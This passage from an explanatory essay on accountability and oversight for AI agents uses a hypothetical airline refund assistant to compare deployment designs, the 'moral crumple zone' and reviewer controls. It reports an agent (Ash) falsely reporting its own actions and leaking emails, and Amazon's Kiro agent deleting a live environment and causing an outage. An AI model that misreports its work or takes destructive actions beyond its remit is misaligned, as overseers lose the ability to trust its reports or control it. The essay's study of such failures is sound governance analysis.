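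The study shows that such failures can happen, but it did not measure how often. The software was new and often broke down, the researchers were deliberately looking for weaknesses, and today's models may do better. But the refund assistant is more exposed than Ash in one respect, because its whole job is to take requests from people who don't own it. The airline has to decide which of those requests a customer is entitled to make.

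Ash's false report also shows that a log should record what an agent's tools did, not only the agent's description of it. A chatbot that wrongly tells a customer it has deleted her data gives her a false answer, but people and other programs may rely for months on the same claim in an agent's record of completed work.

### The person who absorbs the blame

A named owner is easy to blame but may have had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone" in 2019. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

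Medsker and Virmani see this in an outage at Amazon in December 2025. The company's coding agent, Kiro, was assigned to fix a defect in a live service. It deleted the service's whole environment to rebuild it, causing a thirteen-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called this user error because the engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani object that the engineer couldn't interrupt the agent, and that Amazon had never extended its two-person approval rule to AI agents. Amazon had a point about the permissions, but whoever decided not to extend the approval rule seems at least as responsible as the engineer.

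SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) summarises a study by Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee, who interviewed sixteen workers in healthcare, finance and management. In some of their jobs, the AI was an assistant and the worker made the final decision. In others, the AI was an "arbiter" that made decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and the worker had to explain them. One finance worker described being "the person sitting in front of the customer".

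In the arbiter arrangement, the reverse of deployment A, the machine decides and the person does the talking. Workers sometimes could not explain a refusal or get the system to take account of an unusual case, such as a bankruptcy that followed a medical emergency. They were answerable for decisions they had not made and could not change. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common this is, and the researchers did not speak to the managers who had bought the systems. SmarterArticles also reports a field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology by Anne-Sophie Mayer and two colleagues, who found that employers expected workers to defend decisions an AI had made.

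Managers still have a good reason to name an owner. Suppose that one Sunday night, the assistant in C starts refunding every passenger. If nobody owns it, each employee who notices may assume that stopping it is someone else's job and let the refunds continue. The crumple zone is a reason to give the owner more control rather than a reason to have no owner.

People must be able to exercise that control. Medsker and Virmani argue that people who approve an agent's actions need to know why it proposes an action and whether anyone can reverse that action, need time to think, and need software that enforces their refusal. More broadly, Porter and colleagues say that any assigned role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable and free of conflict with the person's other duties. A clerk who reviews four hundred drafts in four hours has 36 seconds for each, so her role is probably not achievable.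 A manager who can switch off refunds but earns a bonus for processing them cheaply has a conflict.

Companies can also check whether oversight is working. IMDA suggests measuring how quickly reviewers respond and how often they reject or change what an agent proposes. A low rejection rate may mean reviewers approve everything without reading it. But if the assistant is wrong only once in ten thousand refunds, a careful clerk would also reject almost nothing. The airline would learn more by adding a few drafts it knows are wrong and counting how many the clerk catches.

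### Classifying the model, the deployment or the output

The model is the same in A, B and C, so the airline cannot decide which controls it needs by classifying the model. If it treated every use of the model as acting, it would put payment controls on a chatbot that cannot pay anyone, and if it treated every use as talking, C would have no limits. Some tests do apply to the model itself, such as measuring how often it mistakes questions for requests, because every deployment has that weakness.

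Classifying each output is much finer-grained. In deployment C, the assistant explains rules and looks up bookings far more often than it issues refunds, and requiring approval for all of these outputs would overwhelm any reviewer. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, works at this level. It reads files freely but by default asks before editing them or running a command. It can ask again if a command the user approved earlier reappears with a suspicious addition.

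Software can sort many outputs by where they go. In C, it could hold instructions to the payment system for approval and let messages to the customer's screen through. But it would miss a message promising the customer her old fare, which may bind the airline as soon as she reads it. The airline could have a second model check messages for promises, but that model would sometimes be wrong too.

Judging outputs one at a time can also miss a harmful sequence. Ash gave away a list of emails and then their contents. A reviewer who saw only the request for the list might have approved it.

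The deployment is the most useful unit for decisions the airline has to make in advance, such as what to tell customers, which permissions to grant and who can stop the system. Outputs matter for deciding when the assistant must ask. This gives roughly the following for the three deployments.

| | A: answers the customer | B: drafts a refund for the clerk | C: issues the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
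| **AI notice to the customer** | Yes | Yes, unless a clerk properly reviews and sends the messages | Yes |
| **Outputs that need a check** | Promises and statements of the fare rules | The same, and every refund | The same, and every refund |
| **Who approves a refund** | Nobody, since it cannot issue one | The clerk | The customer, plus a clerk for large sums |
| **How to stop it** | Take the chat offline and correct wrong answers | Stop sending drafts to the clerk | Cut off access to payments |

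These entries can quickly go out of date. An engineer can turn A into C in an afternoon by connecting the assistant to the payment system, and the customer may see the same chat window. IMDA recommends that companies define which changes require a new review, including new tools, model updates and greater autonomy. B can change without any engineering if the clerk stops reading the drafts.
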